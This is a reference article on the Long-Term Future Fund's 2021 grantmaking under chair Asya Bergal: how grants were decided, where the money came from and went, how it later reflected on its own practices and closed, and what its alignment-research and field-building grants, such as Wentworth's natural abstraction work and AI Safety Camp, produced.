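# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 grants under chair Asya Bergal

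## How the fund worked in 2021 and where the money went

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) operated from 2017 to 2026, using donations to make grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as those from advanced AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone could donate or apply for a grant, and a committee of part-time fund managers chose what to fund. Many of the grants were small and went to individuals, a kind of grant few other funders offered when the LTFF began. The fund was part of EA Funds, which collects donations for several funds connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. The LTFF's managers were guided by longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

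Asya Bergal joined the committee in June 2020 and became its chair in February 2021. Bergal's main job was at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which gave the fund a large grant at the end of 2021. The other regular managers were Adam Gleave, an AI researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Oliver Habryka, who ran the discussion site LessWrong. The fund also tried out guest managers, who served temporarily under close supervision. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists three for the spring round: Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Ozzie Gooen, who built forecasting software. Hubinger later became a regular manager. Luisa Rodriguez, who had researched nuclear war, was a guest manager in June and July, according to *July 2021*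 by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. Nobody on the committee worked for the fund full time, and Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) puts the usual commitment at three to ten hours a week.

### From application to grant

In the spring of 2021 the fund received 129 applications. Managers rejected 33 at first sight ("desk rejection") and evaluated the other 96, as Bergal (2021) reported in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*. Linchuan Zhang, who became a manager in January 2022, knew of no formal policy on desk rejections but wrote that such rejections usually went to projects with no visible link to the long-term future, such as animal shelters or criminal justice reform.

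The chair assigned each remaining application to one manager, who read the applicant's work, asked for references and sometimes held a call. Gooen estimated that a typical $20,000 project took ten hours to evaluate, while a $4 million project could take over sixty, even if its leaders asked the LTFF for only $20,000. Because the committee had only a few hours a week, it leaned towards small projects.

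The other managers could then comment in a shared document and score the grant. In the May round, four of the six managers gave the maximum score to a grant for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, while one gave less and one gave none. The managers did not have to agree. Bergal wrote that the committee gave strong weight to a single manager's enthusiasm, and that many grants had not met one or more of the other managers' standards for funding.

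Managers with a conflict of interest stayed out of the vote and the final discussion. Five of the 27 grants in the May report carry a recusal note, which is a lot, but about what one would expect when six people from a small field judge their colleagues. Recusal did not always keep a manager's opinion out of the decision. Gleave recused himself from a grant for research engineers at CHAI, but Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, had asked him early on about the two engineers and counted his good opinion of them in their favour.

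Managers referred some approved applications to private donors instead of paying them from the fund. They did this when an applicant could not accept a public report, or when the work, such as "independent study", was hard to defend as charitable. The May report mentions two referrals worth $120,000, and the December report mentions two worth $110,000.

Managers funded 25 of the 96 applications they evaluated in spring, or 26%. They funded 54% in the last months of the year, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues in *December 2021*, with desk rejections excluded from both rates. In the comments on the EA Forum copy of that report, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' *Long-Term Future Fund*, one reader took the 54% rate as a sign that far more people should apply. Zhang replied that about half was normal, since an Open Philanthropy programme had funded 25 of 53 comparable applications, and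 that such rates depended more on who applied than on how the funder worked.

This may explain the 54%, but it doesn't explain why the fund's own rate doubled within a year. Managers may have desk-rejected more applications, which would raise the rate among the rest without any change in standards. The December report doesn't give the number of desk rejections. But they can't fully explain the fund's growth, because the share of all applications that it financed also rose, from 34 of 211 in 2020 to 263 of 878 in the year from March 2022. Better applicants or lower standards could each have caused that rise. In March 2021, when the team was new and one manager felt less on top of the round than before, Bergal considered whether standards had fallen and judged that the old committee would have made much the same decisions.

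### The totals and what they paid for

| Payout report | Grants made | Total | Grantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | November 2020 to spring 2021 | $1,650,795 | 27 |
| July 2021 | to July 2021 | $982,469 | 18 |
| December 2021 | August to December 2021 | $2,081,577 | 34 |
| Sum | | $4,714,841 | 79 |

The fund's web page for December also shows a second total, $2,123,577, with no explanation for the extra $42,000. Using either figure, the fund spent more than three times as much in 2021 as the $1.4 million it spent in 2020. The 2021 total was in the lower half of what the managers had thought possible. In March, Bergal had called $4–8 million no longer implausible, up from an earlier guess of $2 million, and the May report gave a range of $3–8 million.

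The three reports itemise 77 of the 79 grants. Those 77 grants total $4,408,366, including $110,000 that private donors paid in the last period. The categories below are this reference's own, and some grants could fit more than one category.

| Purpose | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment research and study | 29 | $1,920,578 | 44% |
| Field-building | 15 | $1,013,622 | 23% |
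| Forecasting and AI strategy | 8 | $579,952 | 13% |
| Everything else | 25 | $894,214 | 20% |

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Field-building means bringing people into a research field and training or supporting them. Half of the 77 grants were for $33,000 or less, and six grants of $200,000 or more made up a third of the money.

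Biology and pandemics account for about half of the "everything else" row. The largest of these grants, $250,000, paid for Kristaps Zilgalvis to take a four-year biology degree at the University of California San Diego so he could later work on reducing biological risks. Bergal argued that attending a good American or British university raises a person's future impact, but worried that funding undergraduate degrees would attract people who only pretend to care about the cause. Another $100,000 went to the mathematician Po-Shen Loh for NOVID, an app that warned users when an infection was a few steps away in their network of contacts. Gooen was at first highly sceptical, but several researchers gave good references, and he thought the app could yield useful data for later pandemics. He used it for about three weeks and saw no cases, probably because few people nearby had the app. Smaller biology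 grants included $37,500 for software to detect new pathogens in environmental samples.

The Center for Election Science received $50,000 to campaign for approval voting, in which voters may choose every candidate they find acceptable. Gleave thought this would favour candidates with broad support and so make politics more stable. But the centre had won only in cities, Fargo and St Louis, while the long-term future depends mostly on national governments. A representative of the centre objected in the comments that state ballot initiatives could bring the method into federal elections. Gleave agreed about Congress, but he expected presidential elections to remain two-candidate races until approval voting could decide a majority of the electoral college.

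This row also includes two doctorates in AI policy and governance ($121,672 and $8,000), because they are neither technical research nor forecasting. It also covers grants for a book on the history of longtermist thought and a study of islands that might survive a nuclear winter. By the December report, the island study had found that some places could probably feed their people, but that food alone would not keep a technological society going if trade broke down. Peter Hartree's $60,000 for independent study, from a private donor, was meant to last six months and lasted eleven. Hartree reported that illness had badly slowed the studying, and that the money had also paid for a start on audio versions of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's papers. Dan Hendrycks did not take up another grant in the row, $10,000 for a competition to measure wellbeing, but the July total still includes it.

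### Where the money came from

The May round used up most of the fund's balance, so the managers sought larger donors. They applied for $1–1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking programme financed largely by the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and received $675,000 from Tallinn. At the end of the year, the fund received $1,417,000 through SFF and $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy, a total of $4 million. Bergal concluded that small donors would no longer be enough and that the fund would rely mainly on large ones.

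The LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) were closely connected. SFF asks a group of recommenders to estimate how valuable extra money would be to each applicant, and its funders then decide how far to follow each recommender. Habryka was one of the six recommenders in the round that awarded the LTFF its $675,000 (*SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2021).

SFF also agreed to share the cost of two grants from the May report. The LTFF gave David Krueger $200,000 for his new AI safety laboratory at Cambridge, on the understanding that it would receive the first $120,000 of anything SFF later awarded him. Loh needed a commitment before SFF could decide, so the LTFF advanced him money that SFF might later repay. The first $100,000 of any SFF award for NOVID would go to NOVID, and the next $100,000 to the LTFF.

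SFF's list has $1,000,000 for Krueger's group, which easily met his condition and was enough to trigger the whole $120,000 and cut the LTFF's share to $80,000. Loh's case is less clear, because the list names neither him nor NOVID. It does include his education company, Expii, Inc., with $347,000 from Tallinn and $41,000 from a second funder, Jed McCaleb. This is probably the NOVID money, in which case the LTFF was due its full $100,000. The list doesn't show whether SFF paid, because it has no line for a repayment and consists of recommendations, some of which, SFF warned, might never turn into grants.

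### Rolling applications and late reports

Between the May and July reports, the fund began accepting applications at any time instead of in three rounds a year. It also began letting grantees opt out of public reports, which it had previously required for every grant.

Bergal pushed for both changes and still defended them in 2023. She believed rolling applications had helped the fund a great deal, because it saw projects that funders with fixed deadlines or narrower programmes never did. But part-time managers now had dozens of separate deadlines instead of one busy period they could plan around. Optional reporting attracted people who would not have applied otherwise, but it also left a fair amount of money unreported. Only two grantees in the December report opted out, yet by subtraction they received between $306,000 and $417,000, or 15 to 20% of the total, depending on whether the report's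 $2,081,577 includes the private donors' money. From January 2022 to April 2023 the unreported share was 11%.

The December report did not appear until August 2022, and a reader asked why it had taken more than eight months. Caleb Parikh, who by then ran EA Funds, agreed that it was much too late. He explained that write-ups take time from the same few people who evaluate grants, and that more staff would not help much because the managers have to explain their own decisions. He also argued, expecting readers to dislike it, that the fund had less of a duty to be transparent to the public because so much of its money came from Open Philanthropy. This argument has some logic, since a large donor can ask the fund directly. But applicants had also used the reports to judge whether applying was worth the effort, and Open Philanthropy's access did not help them.

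Bergal described a choice between two ways for the fund to do good, teaching the community how grantmakers think or making more good grants, and preferred the second. The detailed write-ups stopped for a long time after the December report. Bergal had hoped that managers would keep publishing their reasoning voluntarily, but admitted in 2023 that this was obviously not going to happen without encouragement.

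### Self-criticism and the charge of insularity

By 2023 the committee was handling about four times as many applications as in 2020, and Bergal thought it had coped badly and accepted a fair share of the blame. The median reply took 29 days, some applicants waited far longer, and the fund could not answer urgent requests reliably. The committee had also changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", in which most applications were examined by only one manager before the chair took a second look. Most of this describes 2022 and 2023, when more applicants turned to the LTFF after the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to the same causes. In 2021 the discussions were still lively, judging by the long write-ups in the May report. Bergal criticized how the fund treated applicants but saw no particular reason to think that the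 quality of its grants had declined.

Rebecca Kagan, a later manager who wrote none of the 2021 reports, was less sure about the grants. Commenting on Bergal's post, Kagan described managers who had very little time and a fair amount of power, and who relied on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants. In Kagan's account, effective altruists and members of the LessWrong community got money easily, while the fund tended to miss promising people whom nobody on the committee knew. It also struggled with ambitious new organisations, which take longest to evaluate, and was more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them.

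The 2021 reports fit this description fairly well. They cite references from trusted people throughout, and strangers mostly got small sums. Marc-Everin Carauleanu, "pretty unknown to all of us" in Hubinger's words, received $2,491. Toby Bonvoisin, whom Bergal did not know, received $18,000 after a call. Zilgalvis got far more, but a biosecurity researcher had vouched for him. The reports cover only successful applicants, though, so nobody outside the fund can tell how many good strangers it turned away.

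A commenter had raised a related worry in April 2021: managers who fund what they expect others to consider good will end up funding conformists, while breakthroughs come from mavericks. Bergal answered that the fund had deliberately picked managers with different views. Bergal also thought that weak work damages a young field by driving away able newcomers. Picking managers with different views is a decent reply to the charge of uniform opinions, but it doesn't address Kagan's point, since people can disagree about a great deal and still all know the same applicants.

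Kagan proposed to fix this by hiring people with more time and less expertise. Bergal resisted because she had found that weaker evaluators missed important considerations, so the chair had to reread the applications and became even more of a bottleneck. Parikh had learned a similar lesson from hiring people close to the hiring bar, though he was open to junior positions with proper supervision.

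### Closure in 2026

In 2023 EA Funds set out to separate itself from Open Philanthropy, and Bergal stepped down as chair as part of that. The LTFF's closure became public on 11 August 2026. The EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives the same date for the launch of the fund's successor. By then the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, so the 79 grants of 2021 were roughly a tenth of the total number.

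Parikh explained the closure in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The managers had other work they considered more valuable, many other funders now made AI safety grants, and the unusual grants Parikh liked best caused legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. He did not want a new team to use the fund's name, because its record reflected the judgement of particular people. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform Habryka had started. Lightcone Commons has since decided its first round of grants. The other $0.9 million or so was seed money for the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

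The new fund keeps the rolling applications and the small early grants. It has a full-time team, as Kagan had wanted, and promises quarterly public reports. Donors will have to judge it afresh. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the charity relied on the LTFF for its recommendations after a 2023 evaluation, but it has not yet evaluated the successor and does not apply the earlier verdict to it.

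## Grants to alignment researchers and what came of them

Technical alignment research received more of the fund's 2021 money than anything else, and its results are hard to judge. Most of these grants paid for someone's time to think, study or write, and people in the field disagree about which of this work is useful. So the managers argued mainly about whether applicants had done good work before and whether anyone else would pay them.

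*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, published in June 2021, gave some evidence of how earlier grants of this kind had turned out. Nuño Sempere wrote it at Gooen's suggestion, reviewing the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. Sempere quickly searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, then judged whether the project had done what the grant was for.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Amount |
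|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Sum | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, or 11 of 17 excluding the grantees about whom Sempere found little. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of money that went to successful grants than to the share of grants that succeeded. He found the rate a bit disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

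These numbers are a rough baseline at best. Sempere skipped another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and published only two of the individual verdicts. When he followed up on some of the grantees with no visible output, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A count of successes also doesn't measure how much good the money did, since a single grant could account for nearly all of it. And the fund had changed by 2021. Still, grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better.

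### Backing a track record

John Wentworth's $35,000 grant was the one most clearly based on a track record. He wanted to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out in three parts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). First, a short summary of a physical system usually contains everything about it that matters far away. For example, a gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but the gear's angle of rotation is all you need to predict the rest of the gearbox. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use every day, such as "tree" or "car". Third, many different kinds of mind, including AI systems, will learn roughly the same concepts.

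This matters for alignment because people care about trees and other people, not about arrangements of particles. Designers can at least describe the right goals to an AI that shares their concepts, but if its concepts are alien, they may not even be able to state what they want in terms it uses. Wentworth hoped eventually to build a "thermometer" for abstractions, a program that finds the natural concepts in any environment, so that it could be run on the real world to see whether people recognised the results.

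Hubinger, who wrote up the grant for the Long-Term Future Fund, was excited by the project, though he didn't expect it to change his mind much about whether AI would turn out aligned "by default". He would have backed Wentworth anyway, because he thought researchers who have shown they can do good work should get "a sort of tenure", so that they feel free to pursue ideas others find unpromising. He also cited the enthusiasm of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Their support was informed but hardly independent, since both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Hubinger did.

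Six months later, Wentworth published an update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, but he had not tested the hypothesis. He had planned to start with linear systems, whose abstractions he could already compute, and to treat more complicated systems as approximately linear in small regions. The plan failed because in chaotic systems small uncertainties grow until they wipe out most information about the starting state, and Wentworth found that you can't tell which information will survive by looking at one small region.

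Wentworth's main result was the Telephone Theorem, which he named after the children's game. As information passes through layer after layer of a system, in the long run it is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. It can be perfectly conserved only when some quantity is exactly equal in both parts of the system, as with the conserved energy of a gas. The theorem was useful because one can look for such quantities by solving equations, which is much easier than averaging over every possible state of the noise in between. Wentworth had found half of the argument early on, decided it was a dead end, and dropped it for two and a half months.

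Wentworth thought he was very close to a program that could take in a simulation and return its natural abstractions. The fund's managers recommended a further $50,000 for six months of general research, and a private donor paid it. Habryka also approved $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice, despite having little information about Eziz.

Jenner, Lang and Chan, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), wrote out formal proofs of several of the results but criticised the agenda's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. They doubted that more theory was a good way to find out whether different minds share concepts. Wentworth basically agreed that some key claims lacked theoretical support. He had assumed that the surviving information would fit into a short summary, but now thought this might not always be true.

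*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, September 2025) is the best answer to part of this criticism. It proves when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. Each variable has to account for everything the two observations have in common, so once you know it, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that she could work out her variable from Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

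She has that guarantee if and only if her variable is also redundant, meaning that it can be determined from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Redundancy is sufficient because a variable that shows up in both observations is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable has to contain everything they have in common. It is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since once he knows X₁, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. If Alice can still recover her variable, it must be a function of X₁. The same argument applies to X₂.

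A variable that passes both tests is a "natural latent". For two distant chunks of gas in equilibrium, temperature is a natural latent because you can measure it from either chunk, and once you know it, the details of one chunk give you no information about the other. A coin's bias doesn't qualify if each observation is a single flip, because you can't determine the bias from one flip. The theorem also has a version that allows small errors, in which redundancy requires only that H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each observation, where H measures the uncertainty that remains about Λ once you know Xᵢ. The translation is then approximate too.

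The theorem proves something about the third part of the hypothesis, but only conditionally. Many systems contain no natural latent, and the theorem doesn't establish that the concepts people care about are natural latents. As evidence that minds converge, Wentworth and Lorell cite other people's work, including a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and others that suggests different neural networks largely arrive at common internal representations.

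Wentworth's status report, *The Plan* (2025), calls natural latents a major foothold and says he and Lorell are now looking for the next one. They still don't know which ways of representing an abstraction are natural, or how to derive the laws that connect abstractions, such as the gas laws, from low-level details. One reader replied that the theory was too simple and probably "basically useless", and that concepts like love and humour may depend on having a humanlike mind. If that is right, the hypothesis could hold for gases and gears but fail for much of what people value. The agenda has also stayed small, with an estimated one to ten full-time-equivalent researchers, according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*.

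The Telephone Theorem came out of the six months the fund paid for. The 2025 paper followed four years later, with a co-author and after further funding, so the first grant was at most an early contribution to it. The $35,000 still looks well spent, at least if you think the theory is worth having. Wentworth's "tenure" had limits, though. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, someone evaluating a later application to the fund complained that Wentworth hadn't written much about his central agenda, and wanted to understand it at least in broad terms before finishing the evaluation.

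Hubinger also extended the tenure argument to people who worked with a proven researcher. David Reber received $3,273 to build a demonstration of a cautious, "pessimistic" learning agent designed by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter. Hubinger suspected that the agent's guarantees would not hold in deep learning, but he trusted Cohen's record, and Cohen was keen to work with Reber. By the July report, Reber had stopped working with Cohen. Hubinger left the choice of collaborator to Cohen, and the fund gave James Bernardi $28,320 to take over the project.

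That is a weakness of using one person's reputation to vouch for another, though a minor one in this case. Reber went on to a doctorate in AI at Columbia, and the fund gave him another $20,000 so that he had time to read about AI safety and find mentors. It declined to buy him out of teaching, partly because Hubinger thought teaching would be good for him.

### Backing a person despite doubts about the direction

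Alexander Turner, a doctoral student working on impact measures, was a harder case for Habryka. Impact measures penalize an AI for side effects. A robot told to fetch coffee quickly might knock over a vase on the way, and an impact measure would penalize that without anyone having to list vases in advance. It is hard to define "side effect" precisely enough for a machine, and Turner's $30,000 grant was for continuing, and perhaps finishing, his work on a formal definition.

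It was Turner's third grant of that size from the fund. When Habryka recommended the first, in April 2019, he thought impact measures were very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems of alignment. He worried that the grant would draw attention away from better approaches, and wouldn't have made it without endorsements from other researchers he trusted. But he liked how Turner worked. Turner had taught himself the mathematics by reading textbooks and publishing reviews of them, started on the open problems long before he finished studying, and asked for criticism early.

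By September 2020 Habryka was still sceptical but "substantially more open" to the approach. He now also argued that when many people doubt a promising idea, few others will work on it, so the person who does is harder to replace. He praised the effort Turner put into explaining his ideas, notably in the series of posts "Reframing Impact". In 2021 Habryka investigated very little and mostly quoted his earlier reports.

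The first two grants paid for research that partly won over Habryka, who had been sceptical. This is some evidence in the grants' favour, although he had chosen to fund the work and was not a neutral judge of it. The argument about replaceability is weaker than it looks, because people also neglect bad ideas. It supports a grant only if there is a separate reason to think the idea promising, and here that reason came largely from other researchers' opinions.

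Joe Collman, an independent researcher, received $35,000 in July, his third grant in under two years. He worked on amplification, a family of methods for using AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones, and on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Collman had identified a new problem with debate, but Gleave thought the field had more pressing ones and would normally have expected more finished research by then. Gleave gave him the benefit of the doubt because the research questions were risky, but warned that he would put more weight on concrete output next time.

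Gleave also set a high bar for independent research, since few people work well alone. Adam Shimi, a computer scientist with a new doctorate, met it with a plan to define "goal-directedness" and a good review of the literature. Shimi received $60,000 for a year, and Hubinger was mentoring him for about an hour a week. In the December round, described by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, Shimi received another $17,355 because money was tight. Hubinger had stayed out of the vote on the first grant but evaluated the second, and he doesn't explain the change in his write-up.

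Alex Flint received $80,000 to examine the hidden assumptions in how alignment researchers frame their problems. Habryka ranked Flint's writing among the best by independent researchers. He feared the field would drift towards easier problems, which bring prestige faster, and thought clearer statements of the hard ones would help prevent it.

### Paying for doctorates

Gleave was often reluctant to pay for doctorates because of adverse selection. Governments, universities and supervisors all fund doctoral students, and the strongest candidates can usually get money from one of them. Applicants to a small outside fund will therefore include many people whom everyone else has turned down.

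Amon Elders received $250,000, one of the fund's largest grants of the year, despite the worry about adverse selection. After Brexit, Britain had little doctoral funding for people who weren't British citizens, and the deadlines for what remained had passed, so waiting would have delayed Elders by a year. His ineligibility for most of the usual funding and the five offers he eventually received, including ones from Oxford and Cambridge, are convincing reasons not to treat his lack of funding as a sign of low ability.

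It doesn't resolve Gleave's other worry, that Elders might end up working on topics with no bearing on the long-term future. Elders was interested in robustness, or how well a system performs when conditions differ from its training, but his plans were tentative. Researchers tend to stay in the same area because teams hire people who have already done similar work.

The fund gave Chad DeChant $90,000 to finish his doctorate at Columbia on getting AI agents to report their own actions accurately. He was in his last year and had switched to a supervisor who couldn't pay him.

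Aryeh Englander received $100,000 to go half-time at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, a large research lab affiliated with the US government, while he took a doctorate at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Hubinger called the grant "quite marginal" because the university had little name recognition elsewhere and Englander would do less safety work in the meantime. But the laboratory required a doctorate of anyone who wanted to lead an AI safety project, and Hubinger wanted someone there who understood the subject in case the laboratory became important in AI. The case for the grant therefore depended on Englander staying at the laboratory, which he said he planned to do.

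Some students already had a stipend and wanted more money so they could work more. Gleave treated this as buying hours. He guessed that an extra $20,000 a year, spent on things like a cleaner and a better home office, would free up two to eight hours of productive work a week. Over a working year of 50 weeks, the sums come out like this:

| Extra hours a week | Extra hours a year | Price per hour | Gleave's view, for a typical junior safety researcher |
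|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 400 | $50 | Very excited to buy |
| 4 | 200 | $100 | Weakly in favour |
| 2 | 100 | $200 | Leaning against, but unsure |

The result depends almost entirely on how many hours the money frees up, which was a guess. Gleave added that he might pay four times more or less depending on the person. The calculation still shows what one would have to believe to justify a grant. If the money frees up only two hours a week, for example, funding an average student isn't worthwhile.

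Gleave would pay a bit more for people already in the field. He argued that ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of work are better than eleven who each produce one, because a larger field spends more time on communication and its reputation depends on the average quality of its members. But people halfway through a doctorate will probably carry on without help. Paying someone to start one could change their career, but Gleave thought the fund's doctoral grants had mostly got people started sooner.

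Gleave applied this reasoning to an anonymous student who received $41,869 for two years. The student's work had not yet been aimed at the long-term future, and Gleave saw about a 25% chance that this wouldn't change within three years, in which case he would regret the grant. Predictions like this are useful from a funder because people can check them later, though only the fund can check this one, since the student is anonymous.

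Smaller grants paid for training at an earlier stage. Andrei Alexandru, a software engineer, received $27,645 for a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge. Hubinger favoured most applications of this kind and saw no strong reason to treat this one differently. Benedikt Hoeltgen received $19,020 for ten months of research with a group at Oxford. Gleave expected this to help him get into a good doctoral programme.

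### Funding a laboratory

Gleave preferred to support students through David Krueger's new group at Cambridge, which received $200,000 for students and computing. He thought CHAI, where he worked, was the only university group with enough people working on technical AI safety. Students interested in safety often had to join labs that worked on something else, and he had advised them to put a programme's quality ahead of its topic. He estimated that training in a safety group would save a graduate six months to a year of catching up. He also hoped Krueger would recruit able students from outside effective altruism, which the field had mostly failed to do.

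The money was unrestricted, so Krueger could spend it on a student whom the fund would have rejected. Gleave accepted this, since Krueger had a strong incentive to pick good students and was probably at least as good a judge of them as the fund. Krueger also needed to make offers before rival universities' deadlines ran out, and he had been appointed to the faculty too late for that year's applicants to get most other funding. Computing power was also limited, with about two graphics processors per student, many of them scattered across small machines.

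Gleave was less sure that the field would continue to lack supervisors. More senior safety researchers were looking for faculty jobs, and if enough of them succeeded, Krueger's group would matter less. Gleave thought the grant "(barely)" cleared the bar on its short-term effects alone.

The fund's July report, by Bergal and colleagues, shows one early result. By then, Krueger was supervising Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, who had already done research on AI safety. The fund gave Krasheninnikov $85,530 to make him more productive, partly because his interests matched Krueger's so well. Gleave referred to his earlier reasoning about top-ups but did not give a number of years, so nobody can calculate the price per hour.

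The fund deserves only part of the credit for what the group did later. Krueger had the Cambridge job before the grant, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended far more money for his group than the LTFF gave. The LTFF's most plausible contribution was speed, since it committed money while Krueger was choosing his first students.

### Speculative bets

Marc-Everin Carauleanu wanted to understand why humans evolved to care about others for their own sake. Hubinger liked the question because evolution is the only process known to have produced minds as capable as ours, so it may hold lessons for people trying to produce new ones with machine learning. If we knew what pressures made humans altruistic, we might learn how to get several AI systems to treat each other and us decently. But evolution and machine learning differ in many ways, so a pressure that worked on our ancestors may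 have no counterpart in training. The grant was only $2,491 for a paper or blog post, so the idea didn't have to be very likely to work to be worth funding.

Hubinger said that the small size of the grants to Carauleanu and Reber lowered the bar for funding them, but only slightly. He thought AI safety had enough money that the fund could raise more whenever it found good projects. If so, a bad grant mostly wastes people's time, and a small grant can waste as much time as a large one.

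Nick Hay's $150,000 was probably the July grant that excited Hubinger most. Hay had a doctorate in machine learning from Berkeley and was to work at CHAI with Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. He planned to build simulated environments in which an AI joins a group of existing agents and has to fit in by working out what roles they play and taking on one of them. No simple score captures "fitting in", so the AI would have to learn from feedback in a complicated way. Hubinger wanted tests that are hard for an interesting reason, because solving them might teach researchers something about alignment. One risk of this design is that an AI could learn to imitate a group's behaviour without acquiring any of its values.

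The largest of these grants was $250,000 for Philip Thomas, a professor, to hire an engineer for a year and build a software library for Seldonian algorithms. The user of a Seldonian algorithm specifies what counts as unacceptable behaviour and how small its probability must be, and the algorithm returns no solution if it can't meet that limit. Ordinary machine learning gives no such guarantee. The guarantee covers only harms that the user can define and measure, which is a serious restriction if the worry is an AI doing something nobody thought of. Hubinger liked the framework more than the existing algorithms, and hoped the library would help Thomas develop it.

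His main concern was that Thomas had very little experience of hiring or managing research engineers and might struggle to turn the money into working software. Hubinger and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity that handled the grant, gave Thomas some help. Earlier in the year Hubinger had approved $48,000 for two research engineers at CHAI, despite his view that a bad engineer can be worse than none. Those two had already done the same job well at CHAI, whereas Thomas still had to find engineers.

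## Grants to field-building projects and what came of them

Most of the alignment grants went to people who had already decided to work on AI safety. About $1 million more went to projects that tried to find and train more such people. These projects' results are a bit easier to count because you can find out what participants did next, though it's much harder to find out what they would have done without the project.

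### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project with a mentor and write up what they find. Participants learn whether the work suits them by trying it. The fund, which had supported earlier camps, gave the organisers $85,000 for a virtual and a physical camp. Habryka, who evaluated the application, called the LTFF the camp's "most central and reliable funder" and for that reason spent more time on the evaluation than before.

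He expressed several doubts about the camp in his earlier write-ups, which the Long-Term Future Fund reprinted in the May report. In April 2019 he worried about personal conflicts, which had affected many participants at past camps, and about a mediocre camp becoming the centre of alignment work in Europe. When the camp applied again, he was less certain about it than about any other grant he recommended that round. Everyone at the second camp had produced something, such as a paper or some code, but he couldn't find any alignment researcher who had commented on it. Beginners need experienced people to tell them whether their ideas make sense, and he suspected the camp didn't provide enough of this feedback.

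In 2021 Habryka surveyed some past participants and talked to alumni who had since done promising work. As far as he could tell, the mentoring had hardly improved. But some alumni reported very large benefits, none reported serious harm, and even the least enthusiastic thought the camp was only slightly worse than what they would otherwise have done. He also decided that there was enough demand for several such programmes, so this one wasn't crowding out a better one. This is decent evidence that the camp did little damage, but weaker evidence that it did much good, because some of the alumni he spoke to were people he already knew had done well.

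Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, published in January 2024, estimates how many people wouldn't have joined the field without the camp. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin tracked 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. Holton then set aside those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed careers. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If the camp changed nobody's career among those who didn't respond, that would be four out of 249, or 1.6%.

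Holton settled on a rate of 5 to 10%. The cost per new researcher then depends on what a camp for 100 people costs:

| Cost of the camp | If 10 become researchers | If 5 become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

People who summarize this work usually cite the middle of the range, $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. At that cost, the LTFF's $85,000 would have produced about three to seven researchers. Arb compared this cost with that of the LTFF's own "upskilling" grants, which averaged $53,000 per person per year.

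The lower figures probably understate the cost, because people who apply to a safety camp are already interested in safety, and some of the eight might have published anyway. Arb also did not try to judge the quality of their research. The camp's organisers had commissioned the study, and Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, although Holton investigated independently. Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb, was one of the few respondents who called the camp pivotal.

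In the discussion of the assessment, one organiser largely confirmed Habryka's point about mentoring. The camp sets a lower bar for its project leads than programmes with famous mentors do, and some leads are learning on the job. The organiser described this as a deliberate choice that lets the camp take far more people. This is a reasonable trade if the aim is to let many people test their interest cheaply, but a poor one if newcomers mainly lack expert feedback.

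AI Safety Camp came close to ending around the time of the assessment. Its ninth edition had 130 participants in 26 projects, but the organisers were running out of money to live on and warned that they would have to leave. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one sceptic put the chance that funders had a good reason for turning the camp down at more than 30%, and asked whether anyone had written the case against it. A former participant found it hard to see how the camp could do net harm.

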